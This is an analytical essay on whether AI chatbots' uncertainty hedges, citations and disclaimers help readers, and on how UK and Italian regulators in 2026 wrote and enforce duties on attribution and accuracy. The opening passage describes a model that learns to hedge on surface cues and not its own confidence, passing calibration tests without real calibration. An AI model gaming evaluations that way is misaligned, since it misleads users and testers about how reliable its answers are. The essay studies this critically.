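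A model can also learn when hedging is expected without using anything like its own confidence. Yona and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that hedges whenever a question mentions someone obscure. It would do well on most trivia tests because models answer less consistently about obscure people. But it would hedge needlessly about an obscure person even when it could answer reliably, and sound certain about a famous one when it was guessing. A tester could check for this by choosing obscure people about whom the model's answers are consistent and famous people about whom they are not.

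### When the model is consistently wrong

When hedging is scored against consistency, a model that repeats a wrong dose in all 20 attempts gets a perfect score for stating it without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can fix them. They defend the measure because it gives hedges a definite meaning: a confident statement means that the model would probably give the same answer again, and a doubtful one means that it might not. They also think faithful hedging is achievable, because a model has to report only its own state and doesn't have to identify which of its answers are correct.

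The argument works for honesty but not for safety. A patient wants to know whether the dose is right, and it helps little to know that the chatbot would repeat its answer. Consistency is some evidence that an answer is true. In one study that Yona and colleagues cite, a consistency-based measure had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. But even a model with perfectly faithful hedges would often sound surer of a wrong answer than of a right one.

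Consistency also depends partly on the developer's choices. Developers can set a model's *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are. At zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so almost any flat assertion would count as faithful. Yona and colleagues note that training a model to be helpful and safe can also narrow the range of its answers and make it more overconfident. Studies also collect the repeated answers in different ways. The 2024 study drew them at random, while *MetaFaith* used a search for the model's most probable wordings, which may agree with one another more often. An auditor who measures consistency should therefore keep both the temperature and the sampling method constant.

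Despite these problems, consistency has a large practical advantage over accuracy because the tester does not need to know the right answer. An auditor could test consistency on real users' questions, including those on which experts disagree, and penalise flat assertions that the model contradicts when asked again. For drug doses and other matters with known answers, the auditor should also test the hedges against accuracy.

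## Testing whether citations and warnings help readers

To judge a citation or uncertainty flag, a tester needs to know whether it gives information about the answer it accompanies and whether readers act on that information. An uncertainty flag can match a model's confidence exactly and still not help a patient who overlooks it, misreads it or takes ibuprofen anyway, and a link to the right leaflet doesn't help a patient who never opens it.

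### How much a label tells the reader

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are wrong. A blanket disclaimer leaves the reader's estimate of an error at 20%. Now suppose the chatbot instead hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Wrong | Right | Chance that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket disclaimer | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Hedge present | 120 | 160 | 43% |
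| Hedge absent | 80 | 640 | 11% |

A reader with time to check 280 answers would catch 120 errors by checking the hedged ones. With only the disclaimer, the reader would have to pick answers at random and would catch about 56 errors.

Real hedges are often less informative than the one in the example, which has an AUROC of 0.70. Tao and colleagues measured 0.76 for GPT-5 Mini's ordinary wording on deliberately obscure questions, but only 0.54 and 0.57 on two other sets. A simple hedge would score 0.54 if it appeared on 28% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Seeing it would raise the reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong from 20% to 26%, and not seeing it would lower that estimate to 18%. Tao and colleagues also scored refusals as zero confidence, so "I don't know" may account for part of even this small difference.

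A citation is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because nearly every answer from a search system has one (92.8% in the audit by Seo and colleagues). If 20% of answers were wrong, including every uncited one, a cited answer would still have a 14% chance of being wrong. The models that cite most often also don't seem to be the most accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% of responses and got 93.7% right, while GPT-5 cited them in 97.8% and got 85.0% right. The study compared only six models, too few to rule out a link between citation rate and accuracy.

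Readers who don't open the cited page learn almost nothing about whether an answer is right. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and the cited page supports 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A reader who opens the page and finds support should lower the estimated chance that the answer is wrong from 20% to 10%, and one who finds no support should raise it to 60%.

### What citations do to trust

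People seem to trust an answer slightly more when it has a citation, even if they never look at the source. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant's answers came with zero, one or five citations. Average trust was 7.73 with none, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gain is less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the analysis makes the gain look more certain than it is by treating each person's ten ratings as independent.

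Some participants got links that a web search had returned for the answer, and others got links from other people's questions. The paper concludes that even these random citations raised trust, but the evidence is weak. In its analysis, a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, but this gain was 0.27 points smaller if the citation was random. The remaining gain of about 0.13 points is probably too small to distinguish from zero.

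The 0.27-point gap between relevant and random links is hard to explain. Participants saw only a numeral such as [1] unless they moved the mouse over it, which they did for 9.8% of cited answers. For the other answers, relevant and random links looked the same. To produce the whole gap, random links would have had to lower ratings by about 2.7 points when participants checked them. But the checked answers with random links averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. Chance differences between the groups of participants probably explain much of the rest. The safer conclusion is that the numeral itself raised trust a little.

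Votes on chatbot answers show a similar pattern. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on a public website where users compared answers from two anonymous search systems. Answers with more citations won more often. An answer that led by one unit in citations on the paper's normalised scale, and was otherwise equal, won about 55% of the votes. The researchers also had a model check whether the sources supported the claims in a sample of about 800 conversations. Answers with a lead in supporting citations won about 57% of the votes, as did answers with a lead in irrelevant citations.

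These are correlations, and systems that search more also cite more, so voters may have been rewarding better research. But a developer who trained a model on such votes could teach it to add links whether or not they support anything.

*SciArena* (2025) reported that researchers voting on scientific answers on its site clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of the site's comparisons, judged by 102 researchers with access to the sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, and one that drew more evenly on different sources was 1.8 points more likely to win.

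Expertise may explain the contrast, but the two sites also work differently. Both answers in a *SciArena* pair come from the same retrieved documents, so extra citations don't indicate extra searching. Developers also can't assume that a judge model's choices will match experts' choices. Hou and colleagues tried four models without giving them access to the sources, and all four favoured varied citations, by 5.2 to 7.5 points.

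### How often readers open the sources

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American users of AI chatbots, in which 94.7% said they check answers some of the time. Reviewing the chatbot's sources was one of the most common methods.

Browsing records show far less checking. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked 900 American adults for the Pew Research Center over a month in 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its results. People clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits to those pages. When there was a summary, they also clicked ordinary results less often (on 8% of visits, compared with 15% without one) and ended their browsing session more often (26% compared with 16%).

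The 1% figure is probably somewhat low. The researchers counted only the first three cited links, and they collected the pages in April for searches made in March, so some links may have changed.

Click rates are higher in experiments. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked about 12%, the highest rates of any system in the study. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports clicks on 25.8% of answers with sources in an online experiment. In a smaller study where 16 participants explained their thinking aloud as they worked, the rate was 63.8%.

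| Setting | What people did | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday Google searches (Chapekis and colleagues) | Clicked a source in the AI summary | About 1% |
| Participants' own questions (Ding and colleagues) | Hovered over a citation | 9.8% |
| Difficult factual questions online (Kim and colleagues) | Clicked a source | 25.8% |
| Questions answered while thinking aloud (Kim and colleagues) | Clicked a source | 63.8% |

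The tasks differ, so the rates are not strictly comparable. But a company that tested its citations on people who knew they were being watched could report that most of them check sources, even though hardly any do at home.

### Whether sources help people reject wrong answers

Higher trust is a benefit only when the answer is right. In their online experiment, Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 people and 12 yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. The AI's answer was right half the time. Each answer came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to real, relevant pages. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI.

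| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources helped people in both columns. They made less difference in the lower two rows, which are closer to ordinary use because chatbots nearly always explain their answers. If people responded in the same way to a chatbot that was wrong 20% of the time, they would reach the right answer 66.0% of the time with an explanation alone and 68.5% of the time with both an explanation and sources.

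When the AI was wrong, participants who opened the sources still got only 37.0% of answers right, but they did better than those who had sources and did not open them (24.2%) and those who had no sources (19.5%). People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so the difference may not be due entirely to the sources.

Sources also made people more confident. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised participants' confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although more than two thirds of those answers were wrong. This experiment was close to a best case because its links led to relevant and mostly accurate pages, which commercial systems often fail to provide.

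### How readers respond to hedges

Readers overestimate how reliable an AI's answer is when it has no hedges. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely an AI's answer was to be right, based on its explanation. Participants' estimates were too high, and longer explanations raised them further even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers also tested nine versions of the explanations, combining three levels of expressed confidence with three lengths. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, participants' estimates came closer to that confidence, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

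The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People who ask easier questions may overestimate the models' accuracy less. But because longer answers raise readers' confidence, developers can undo a hedge by having the model follow "I'm not sure" with three fluent paragraphs.

The way an answer expresses confidence can greatly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase.

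Hedges had a smaller effect when people had a question to answer and could look up the answer elsewhere. In September 2023, 404 Americans each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use the internet to do so. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine that was right half the time. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear, but it seems", and a third saw none.

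Participants who saw AI answers without hedges got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges, the score was 67.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Participants who had no AI did best, with 74.2%. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which gives developers a commercial reason to avoid them.

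The hedges appeared at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. They helped because the AI was so unreliable that almost any extra caution was useful. The next table shows how often participants answered correctly when the AI had hedged its answer and when it had not.

| Type of hedge | AI right: no hedge | AI right: hedge | AI wrong: no hedge | AI wrong: hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
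| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

If people reacted in the same way to a chatbot that was wrong 20% of the time, they would get 82.5% of questions right without a hedge and 81.8% with a first-person hedge. Random hedging would help only if more than about 26% of answers were wrong. The informative hedge from the start of this section, used on 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, would raise the figure from 82.5% to 83.0% if worded in the first person, but would make no difference if worded impersonally.

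These estimates are rough, and people who learned over months that a chatbot's hedges were reliable might respond more strongly. But by these estimates, even a good hedge achieves little when most readers accept the answer anyway and some reject correct answers because of it.

The largest experiment on labels had a similar limitation. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that gave five times the correct starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The researchers assigned confidence labels regardless of whether the answer was right. On average, participants rated the accuracy of answers labelled high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those labelled low confidence at 3.62. Whether the answer was actually right made a difference of the same size.

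The labels stopped affecting trust once the researchers revealed which answers were right. This is only weak evidence against labels, because a reader who already knows whether an answer is right doesn't need one. A fairer trial would use labels that were right more often than chance and let people choose among several answers.

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young users, who disagreed about what a confidence figure meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked, and concluded, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A correct figure could therefore lead that reader to check less than the developer intended.

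### General warnings

The same experiment shows why the effect of a general warning is hard to isolate. Every medical answer, including the one with the dangerous dose, told the reader to consult a healthcare professional. Participants rated medical answers as less accurate than the others, but the subject may have caused this rather than the advice. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to test versions of the medical answers without the advice.

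Making a label more prominent did not clearly help readers. Warren and colleagues showed the same confidence rating either in small text under the answer or in a separate chat bubble. The bubble gave people a slightly worse impression of the chatbot, and there was no sign that it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

People may also stop noticing a warning that they see every day. Ding and colleagues found no decline in how often participants checked citations over ten questions, but a session of about 17 minutes is weak evidence about months of use. Readers seem more likely to stop noticing a blanket disclaimer than a citation, because the disclaimer's wording never changes and it gives them nothing to open.

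A 2025 audit by Desheng Hu and others, cited by Chapekis and colleagues, found AI Overviews on 84% of searches about baby care and pregnancy, often without medical warnings. If warnings appear on some medical answers for reasons unrelated to accuracy, a parent could wrongly take a missing warning as reassurance. People do notice missing labels. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 29 participants said they had gone against the AI's answer when it came without sources.

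### The case for labels that most people ignore

A citation can protect people who never click on it. If 1% of readers open a source and 500 people read the same answer, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them opens it. That person still has to notice any error and report it, but a journalist or a specialist may well do so. This protection works best for answers that many people see, such as a summary above a common search. A chatbot often writes a new answer for each user, and if only one person reads it, there is a 1% chance that anyone opens the source.

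Auditors also depend on visible links. Seo and colleagues, working outside the companies, could check hundreds of thousands of citations only because the systems showed which page was cited for each sentence. A regulator could demand the same records privately, but then journalists and academics could not repeat the audit.

Citations also help establish who is responsible for an answer. A company that links a dose to a leaflet has committed itself to a claim that a court can check against the leaflet. A disclaimer tends to shift responsibility to the user, as when DeepSeek's banner tells Italian users to verify every answer themselves. Some participants in the 2023 medical experiment suspected that hedges were meant to do the same.

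The best case for disclaimers is that they could correct new users' expectations. Someone who assumes a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time would have good reason to be more careful after learning that the true figure is 20%. But "AI can make mistakes" gives no figure, and this reader already expected a few mistakes. A notice with a measured error rate would be more useful, at least the first time someone read it.

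### A test for performative labels

A label can also be performative if it does carry information but nobody makes better decisions because of it. A regulator could test for both failings in three steps:

1. Collect 100 wrong and 100 right answers to questions with known answers, and compare how often the label appears on each. For a citation, compare how often the linked page supports the answer. With samples this small, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points.
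2. Show people the answers with and without the label, using the system's real error rate and without telling them what the test is about. Count how often they end up with the right answer. Detecting a change of 5 points takes about 1,600 independent responses for each version.
3. If ordinary readers do no better, give the answers to people who check facts for a living, and see whether the label helps them find more errors in the same time.

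A label that fails the first step is performative. One that passes it is performative only if it then fails both of the others.

A citation might appear as a small numeral that shows its address when the reader hovers over it. If the links are random, as they were for some participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, this display fails the first step, however much people trust it. With real and relevant links, it should pass. Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that it would also pass the second step, though only narrowly when the answer includes an explanation. At the click rates Chapekis and colleagues recorded, ordinary readers might gain nothing measurable, and the display would then depend on the third step. It would probably pass that step, because a fact-checker with a link doesn't have to search for the source.

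The hedge on 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones passes the first step easily. The second step is harder because the estimated gain of half a point is far below what 1,600 responses could detect. Evidence that the hedge helps might well have to come from fact-checkers, who should benefit because they can check the hedged answers first. The weaker hedge, on 28% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, would probably fail the first step with only 200 answers, since the difference is smaller than the margin of error. The tester would need a larger sample before calling it performative.

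A blanket disclaimer fails the first step because it appears on every answer, whatever experiments on readers show. It may still be worth requiring as a notice to new users, as long as nobody counts it as a flag on a doubtful answer. A developer could make it pass by measuring error rates for different kinds of question and showing the relevant rate with each answer. The patient asking about lisinopril might then read that the system got 12% of drug interaction questions wrong in tests, while someone asking for a capital city would see a much lower figure.

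## Writing the duty and enforcing it: the choices of two regulators

In 2026, two regulators decided what to demand of AI companies on sources and accuracy, and neither set a numerical target. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to take steps towards clear and accurate attribution in its AI search features. The Italian Competition Authority accepted promises, mostly about warnings, from three chatbot companies.

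### What Google has to do

The UK rule grew out of a dispute between Google and publishers. A newspaper can't realistically block Google's crawler, the software that collects web pages for search, because the newspaper would disappear from the search results. Google also uses those pages to write AI Overviews and the answers in AI Mode, its conversational version of search, and people who read these may have no reason to visit the newspaper's site.

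The CMA imposed its requirement on 3 June 2026, and it came into force on 3 December. Publishers can now keep their pages out of Google's AI without Google penalising them in ordinary search. Google must let them withhold a whole directory of a site from the start, and a single page by 3 March 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google will offer these controls worldwide, but the legal duty covers only what people in the UK see.

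Alongside these controls, Google must take "reasonable steps" to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately and to give users a clear way to reach it. It must also explain publicly what those steps are and how it ensures and measures the factuality of its AI features.

This duty protects publishers more directly than readers. It requires Google to credit publishers for content that its search crawler collected, whereas a reader wants to know where a particular claim came from. If the model writes a sentence in an AI Overview without using a retrieved page, and the sentence has no link, no publisher has obviously lost credit and there is probably no breach. Google could therefore comply while leaving the most doubtful sentences uncited. The requirement also does not oblige Google to express doubt in an answer.

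The attribution duty does not cover Gemini, Google's separate chatbot. The CMA's January 2026 consultation document, *Publisher conduct requirement*, argues that competition from other chatbots should push Google to attribute content properly in Gemini. Audits of products that face competition, such as the one by Onweller and colleagues, give little support to this argument.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

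The consultation document contained drafts of the requirement and the notes on how to read it. The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), gives the reasons for the changes.

| Subject | January draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Sufficiently attributed" | Attributed "clearly, accurately", with a clear way to reach the content |
| Which sources users must be able to reach | Those that make a "significant contribution" to the answer | No threshold |
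| User experience, design and variety of sources | Factors in the notes | Factors in the binding text |
| Prominence | Google explains how it makes sources prominent enough | Not mentioned |
| Factuality | Google explains its steps and provides metrics | Google explains its steps, including how it measures factuality |
| Users' thumbs up and down ratings | Suggested for the compliance reports | Not listed |
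| Independent audit | One at the start, to test the opt-out controls | None at the start, but the CMA can order one later |

The final text is stricter on accuracy, which is now part of the requirement itself. Accuracy had appeared only in the draft notes, which Google may depart from if it can show that it complies in another way. But the requirement also includes "end-user experience, design aesthetics and source diversity", which Google can cite whenever someone complains that a link is too small or missing.

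"Significant contribution" would have been the hardest term to apply. Google objected that it is hard to tell which pages contribute significantly to an AI answer, and that to be safe it would have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. In its example, a user asks for the population of London, and the system may retrieve pages about London in Canada before determining that the user means the city in England.

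That example is weak, because a page the system discards has made no significant contribution in any ordinary sense. The broader objection is sound, though, because the CMA would have needed a reliable test of which sources a model used to enforce the term, and none exists yet. The CMA dropped the term because of its ambiguity and these technical difficulties.

Without a threshold, Google chooses which sources to credit. In its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA expects Google to explain how it identifies the content to attribute, but does not say how it should choose.

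Some respondents to the draft wanted the opposite change. OpenAttribution's *CMA Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a response from a group that builds tools for measuring how content contributes to AI answers, argues that counting citations is not enough, because a count does not show whether a page was the main source or a minor one, or whether the answer cited it only to contradict it. The group asked for scores of how much each source influenced the answer, and mentioned its own prototype, which it had not yet run at production scale. Such scores would face the same problem as "significant contribution", since two runs on the same pages can give different citations.

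Publishers also lost the argument over prominence. The News Media Association, which represents British newspapers, wanted prominent attribution designed to encourage readers to visit the original source. One publisher told the CMA that it wanted links in the text itself rather than in a separate panel that users open by tapping an icon. Google (2026) maintained in March that AI Overviews already "make links to sources more prominent". The CMA decided that people can reasonably disagree about design and that prescribing a particular design could harm users or hold back new features.

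That is a fair reason not to dictate the size of a link, but the requirement then depends entirely on how "clearly" is interpreted. An icon that opens a list of sources is arguably clear to anyone who knows what it does, but Chapekis and colleagues found that hardly anyone opens the sources in Google's AI summaries. A rule could leave the design to Google and still require it to report how often people open the sources. The CMA came close to this by requiring Google to give each publisher its own click-through rate.

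### Measuring factuality without giving the result

Under the draft notes, Google would have provided metrics on factuality to help publishers decide whether to let its AI features use their pages. Google replied that the information would help competitors and people trying to game its systems, but not publishers.

The CMA removed the metrics for several reasons. AI answers cannot always be accurate, and the information was commercially sensitive. If only Google published a figure, nobody could compare it with other services, and Google might be at an unfair disadvantage. The CMA had also seen no evidence that Google's features were less factual than comparable ones.

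The point about comparison is a good argument against publishing a single figure, because error rates depend heavily on how a company defines them. But it is not a reason for Google to avoid reporting the figure to the CMA in confidence, where no competitor would see it. Google had suggested giving the CMA a report on factuality after 12 months instead of the proposed metrics.

The lack of evidence is a weaker reason. If companies don't publish comparable figures, a regulator is unlikely to learn which service is worse unless it collects the figures itself.

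Google clearly has some figures. It told the CMA that human raters review examples of AI Overviews to see how well they match the material they were based on. The consultation document also mentions internal reports of factuality levels from July 2024, with the details removed. The raters' task sounds closer to checking whether the sources support an Overview than whether it is true. If Google's public explanation describes this as measuring factuality, publishers will need to know whether "factuality" means support or truth.

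Google could easily fill the explanation with generalities, such as that it uses advanced systems and trained raters to keep its answers accurate and acts on errors when it finds them. In its notes, the CMA asks for somewhat more, including how Google monitors the accuracy of its attributions, how publishers can find mistakes in them, and how Google deals with factual errors. Google may leave out commercial information if publishing it might significantly harm its business, but it has to tell the CMA what it left out and why. It can't justify an omission just by arguing that publishers might opt out if they saw the information, or that it has never published the information before.

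A useful explanation would state how many answers were checked, how Google chose them, what counted as an error, and whether raters opened the linked pages. These details don't reveal the error rate, so the CMA could insist on them under the current text without reopening the argument about metrics.

### Complaints and audits

Several publishers wanted a way to get mistakes in AI answers corrected. Iconic Media, a local news publisher, told the CMA that it could not check its appearances in AI answers by hand at any scale, and asked for alerts and a rapid correction process. The CMA agreed that errors can damage a publisher's reputation. But it rejected a formal complaints process in January and again in June, because complaints could come from a significant share of the billions of websites in Google's index, and because answers to the same question vary so much that a reported error would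 be hard to reproduce.

The argument about volume depends on how many sites would complain. The consultation document puts Google's index at over 20 billion websites. If one in a million complained each year, Google would receive about 55 complaints a day. If one in ten thousand did, it would receive about 5,500. Google already receives hundreds of thousands of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on its AI search features every day. The difficulty of reproducing an answer is a better objection, though Google could reduce that difficulty by storing a copy of each answer for a few weeks.

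The CMA relies on those ratings and on publishers' right to withdraw a page, rather than on complaints. Google considers withdrawal a poor remedy for factual errors, because its answers vary and removing one page may not stop a mistake from recurring. For example, if an AI Overview cites a newspaper for a drug dose that the newspaper never printed, the newspaper can withdraw the article, but it then loses the link, and the wrong dose may reappear with a link to someone else. Until March, the newspaper may have to withdraw the whole directory.

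The CMA had also asked whether publishers should be able to tell Google why they were withdrawing a page. OpenAttribution supported this and suggested a short menu of reasons, such as misrepresentation, poor attribution and lost traffic. The final requirement omits the menu, which is a pity because it would have cost far less than a complaints process and given the CMA some data about attribution. If 10,000 publishers opt out next year, the CMA won't be able to tell from the number alone whether they objected to inaccurate citations or to losing visitors.

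The decision not to require an initial audit matters less for citations than for publishers' opt-out controls. The CMA had proposed that an independent expert test whether pages still appeared in AI features after their publishers had opted out, but the proposal did not include checking whether citations were accurate.

Google called the audit disproportionate and argued that publishers could test the controls themselves by asking questions about their own articles. Such a test can show that a control has failed, because an AI Overview might link to an article the publisher has withheld, but it can't confirm that the control works. If no link appears, the system may still have used the article without showing it.

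Publishers wanted more auditing than the CMA had proposed. The News Media Association argued that one audit would not be enough, given Google's technical advantage, and asked for independent audits throughout the life of the rule. OpenAttribution compared the situation to online advertising, where platforms for years reported their own figures for how many people saw an ad. Advertisers began to trust those figures only when outsiders could verify them. OpenAttribution asked for raw records of which pages Google retrieved, cited and displayed.

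The CMA decided that regular reports from Google would be enough to start with. If it has concerns, it can demand information, commission an expert report or open an investigation. This keeps costs down, but the CMA has to notice a problem before it can use these powers, and most of its information will come from the company it is checking.

### What Google has to report

The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2026) lists what Google's compliance reports must contain. For the opt-out controls, the reports must include data, such as the number of publishers that use each control and the number of pages or sites they apply it to, and explain how Google tested that the controls work. For attribution, the reports must include a detailed description of Google's approach, any changes to it, and copies of the explanations Google has published.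 The list does not include the share of citations that are accurate or any other measured result for attribution.

A general clause could still require Google to report such figures. Google's compliance report "must enable the CMA to verify whether Google has complied", and it should include relevant supporting data and internal documents. Google must also say whether it did any internal or external audits and, if so, give their methods and results. If its raters found that 20% of links in AI Overviews did not support the text beside them, that result would seem to belong in the report.

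The weakness of this clause is that a company without an audit has no results to disclose. Google has to explain publicly how it measures factuality, so it can hardly claim to have measured nothing. But it could measure the general quality of answers without checking individual citations, so the CMA should ask early whether Google keeps a figure for citation accuracy and, if not, ask it to start.

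Google must also summarise the concerns others have raised about its compliance, how it investigated them and what it did in response. This gives the CMA a partial substitute for a complaints process. A publisher that finds a false citation should report it to Google in writing and describe it as a compliance concern, because a thumbs-down rating might never reach the CMA.

Google's first report is due on 3 January 2027 and covers 3 June to 3 December 2026. The attribution duty was in force for only the last day of that period, so the report will mostly describe preparations. The next report, due on 3 July 2027, will be the first to cover a substantial period under it. After that, Google reports once a year. The CMA expects to require a public version or a summary, and will decide what Google has to publish after receiving each report.

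The CMA will also do some monitoring itself. To judge whether the attribution duty is effective, it suggests looking at how often AI answers include links and how many they include, or at evidence of users' trust. Both are poor measures of accuracy. If Google added four irrelevant links to an answer that had four links, three of which supported the text, the number of links would double but the share supporting the text would fall from 75% to 37.5%. Trust might rise too, since people can trust an answer more for having citations they never open.

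### How the CMA could prove a breach

Even a sound study that found many unsupported citations would not prove a breach, because the rule requires only reasonable steps. The CMA would have to identify a reasonable step that Google did not take.

This would be fairly easy for dead links, because a model can test its links before it finishes an answer. If many links in AI Overviews were dead and Google had no such check, the CMA would have a strong case.

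The rule is harder to enforce when links go to real pages that don't support the claim. Google could have a judge model check every citation and delete the ones that fail. But it could reasonably refuse, because judge models also reject many good citations, and deleting those would take credit from the publishers the rule is meant to protect. The CMA would have a better case if Google's own tests had shown that one type of question produced many false citations and the company had done nothing. That evidence would be in internal documents.

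The law helps the CMA to some extent. In its guidance, the CMA expects a company in Google's position to be able to show that it complies. The CMA can also order Google to hand over evidence, and can fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaching a requirement.

Outsiders are in a much weaker position. The CMA notes that publishers could check how Google uses their content by scraping (collecting search results automatically), but that Google's terms of service forbid this. The new metrics will show how often a publisher's content appeared in Google's AI features and how many people clicked through, but not the sentences that Google attributed to the publisher. A newspaper might learn that AI answers cited it 5,000 times in a month without learning whether they represented it correctly.

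The CMA could fill this gap under its existing powers by ordering Google to store a random sample of answers shown to UK users, along with the cited pages as they were at the time. About 180 answers with 12 citations each would give a useful estimate of the support rate, and a small team could check them by hand in a few weeks. The CMA could use the result to decide whether to start asking what steps Google has taken, but not to prove a breach.

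### Italy's warnings

The Italian Competition Authority treated its cases as consumer protection matters because it was concerned that people might use a chatbot without realising that it can make things up. On 30 April 2026, it closed cases against DeepSeek, the French company Mistral, and the chatbot service NOVA AI without finding that any had broken the law. In return, the companies promised permanent disclaimers and fuller warnings before users enter into a contract. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing errors.

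These commitments are legally binding. Under Italian consumer law, a company that breaks them can face a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and the authority can reopen the case. The maximum fine is small for a large AI company and far below what the vetoed New York bill might have cost a popular service.

The permanent disclaimer is easy to enforce because an official in Rome can open the chatbot and see whether it is there. But it applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't flag the doubtful ones.

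The warnings before a contract are somewhat better justified, because they concern a chatbot's general reliability, which someone deciding whether to pay for it needs to know about. But without a measured error rate, a buyer can't compare two services that both carry such a warning.

DeepSeek's promise to invest is the only one of these commitments meant to reduce the errors themselves, and it would be the hardest to enforce. A company can spend heavily on reducing errors without success, or its model can become more accurate for unrelated reasons. Accounts would show whether DeepSeek had spent the money. To find out whether users were better off, the authority would need to put the same questions to the old and new versions and compare the error rates. Without a target, even a disappointing result would not show that DeepSeek had broken its promise.

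Closing the cases this way got users their warnings without years of litigation. But the authority did not establish that a chatbot without such a warning breaks Italian law. The commitments also do not bind other companies, including those that run DeepSeek's freely available models on their own websites.

### Origin labels and developers' own rules

The laws that require labels on AI-generated content have a different purpose. They are meant to tell people that a machine made something.

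The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. It requires hidden data that identifies the provider and the system. China's labelling measures cover text too, and require both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data.

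None of these labelling duties requires an AI system to cite sources for its claims or flag uncertainty. A correctly labelled answer about lisinopril could still cite an invented article and give a wrong dose. An origin label, like a blanket disclaimer, does not help readers tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. The EU's exception for reviewed text, however, gives publishers a reason to make a person responsible for what they print, and that person can be asked about a false citation.

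Developers' own rules go further on doubt. The original 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't specify how confident a model must be before it answers, which would require a threshold of the kind Kalai and colleagues propose.

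Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should be calibrated and open about its confidence. The company has published test results showing how far its models fall short, and few regulators have obtained anything as informative. But Anthropic chooses which tests to report and can stop reporting at any time, and no penalty follows automatically if Claude breaks the rule.

These documents could still be useful to a regulator. A developer that has published a rule about expressing doubt can't easily argue that it is impossible to follow, and a consumer authority could ask whether the product follows it. The documents are less useful on sources. Both companies tell their models not to deceive users, which should rule out knowingly inventing a citation, but a model that produces a false reference by mistake has not obviously broken that rule.

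### The duties side by side

The table lists the duties that regulators have imposed or considered, along with others that a drafter might choose.

| Duty | Test | Access needed | Who can run it | How to meet it emptily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a permanent warning (Italy) | Look for it on the screen | None | Anyone | Show the same words under every answer |
| Label AI-generated content (EU, California, China) | Look for the label or read the hidden data | The text or file, and sometimes a detector | Anyone with the tools | Label an answer full of errors |
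| Show sources | Count answers with links | The answers | Anyone | Link obvious statements and leave doubtful ones uncited |
| Cite only sources that exist | Look up each source, then have a person check the failures | The answers and several databases | Any outsider | Cite real works that have nothing to do with the claim |
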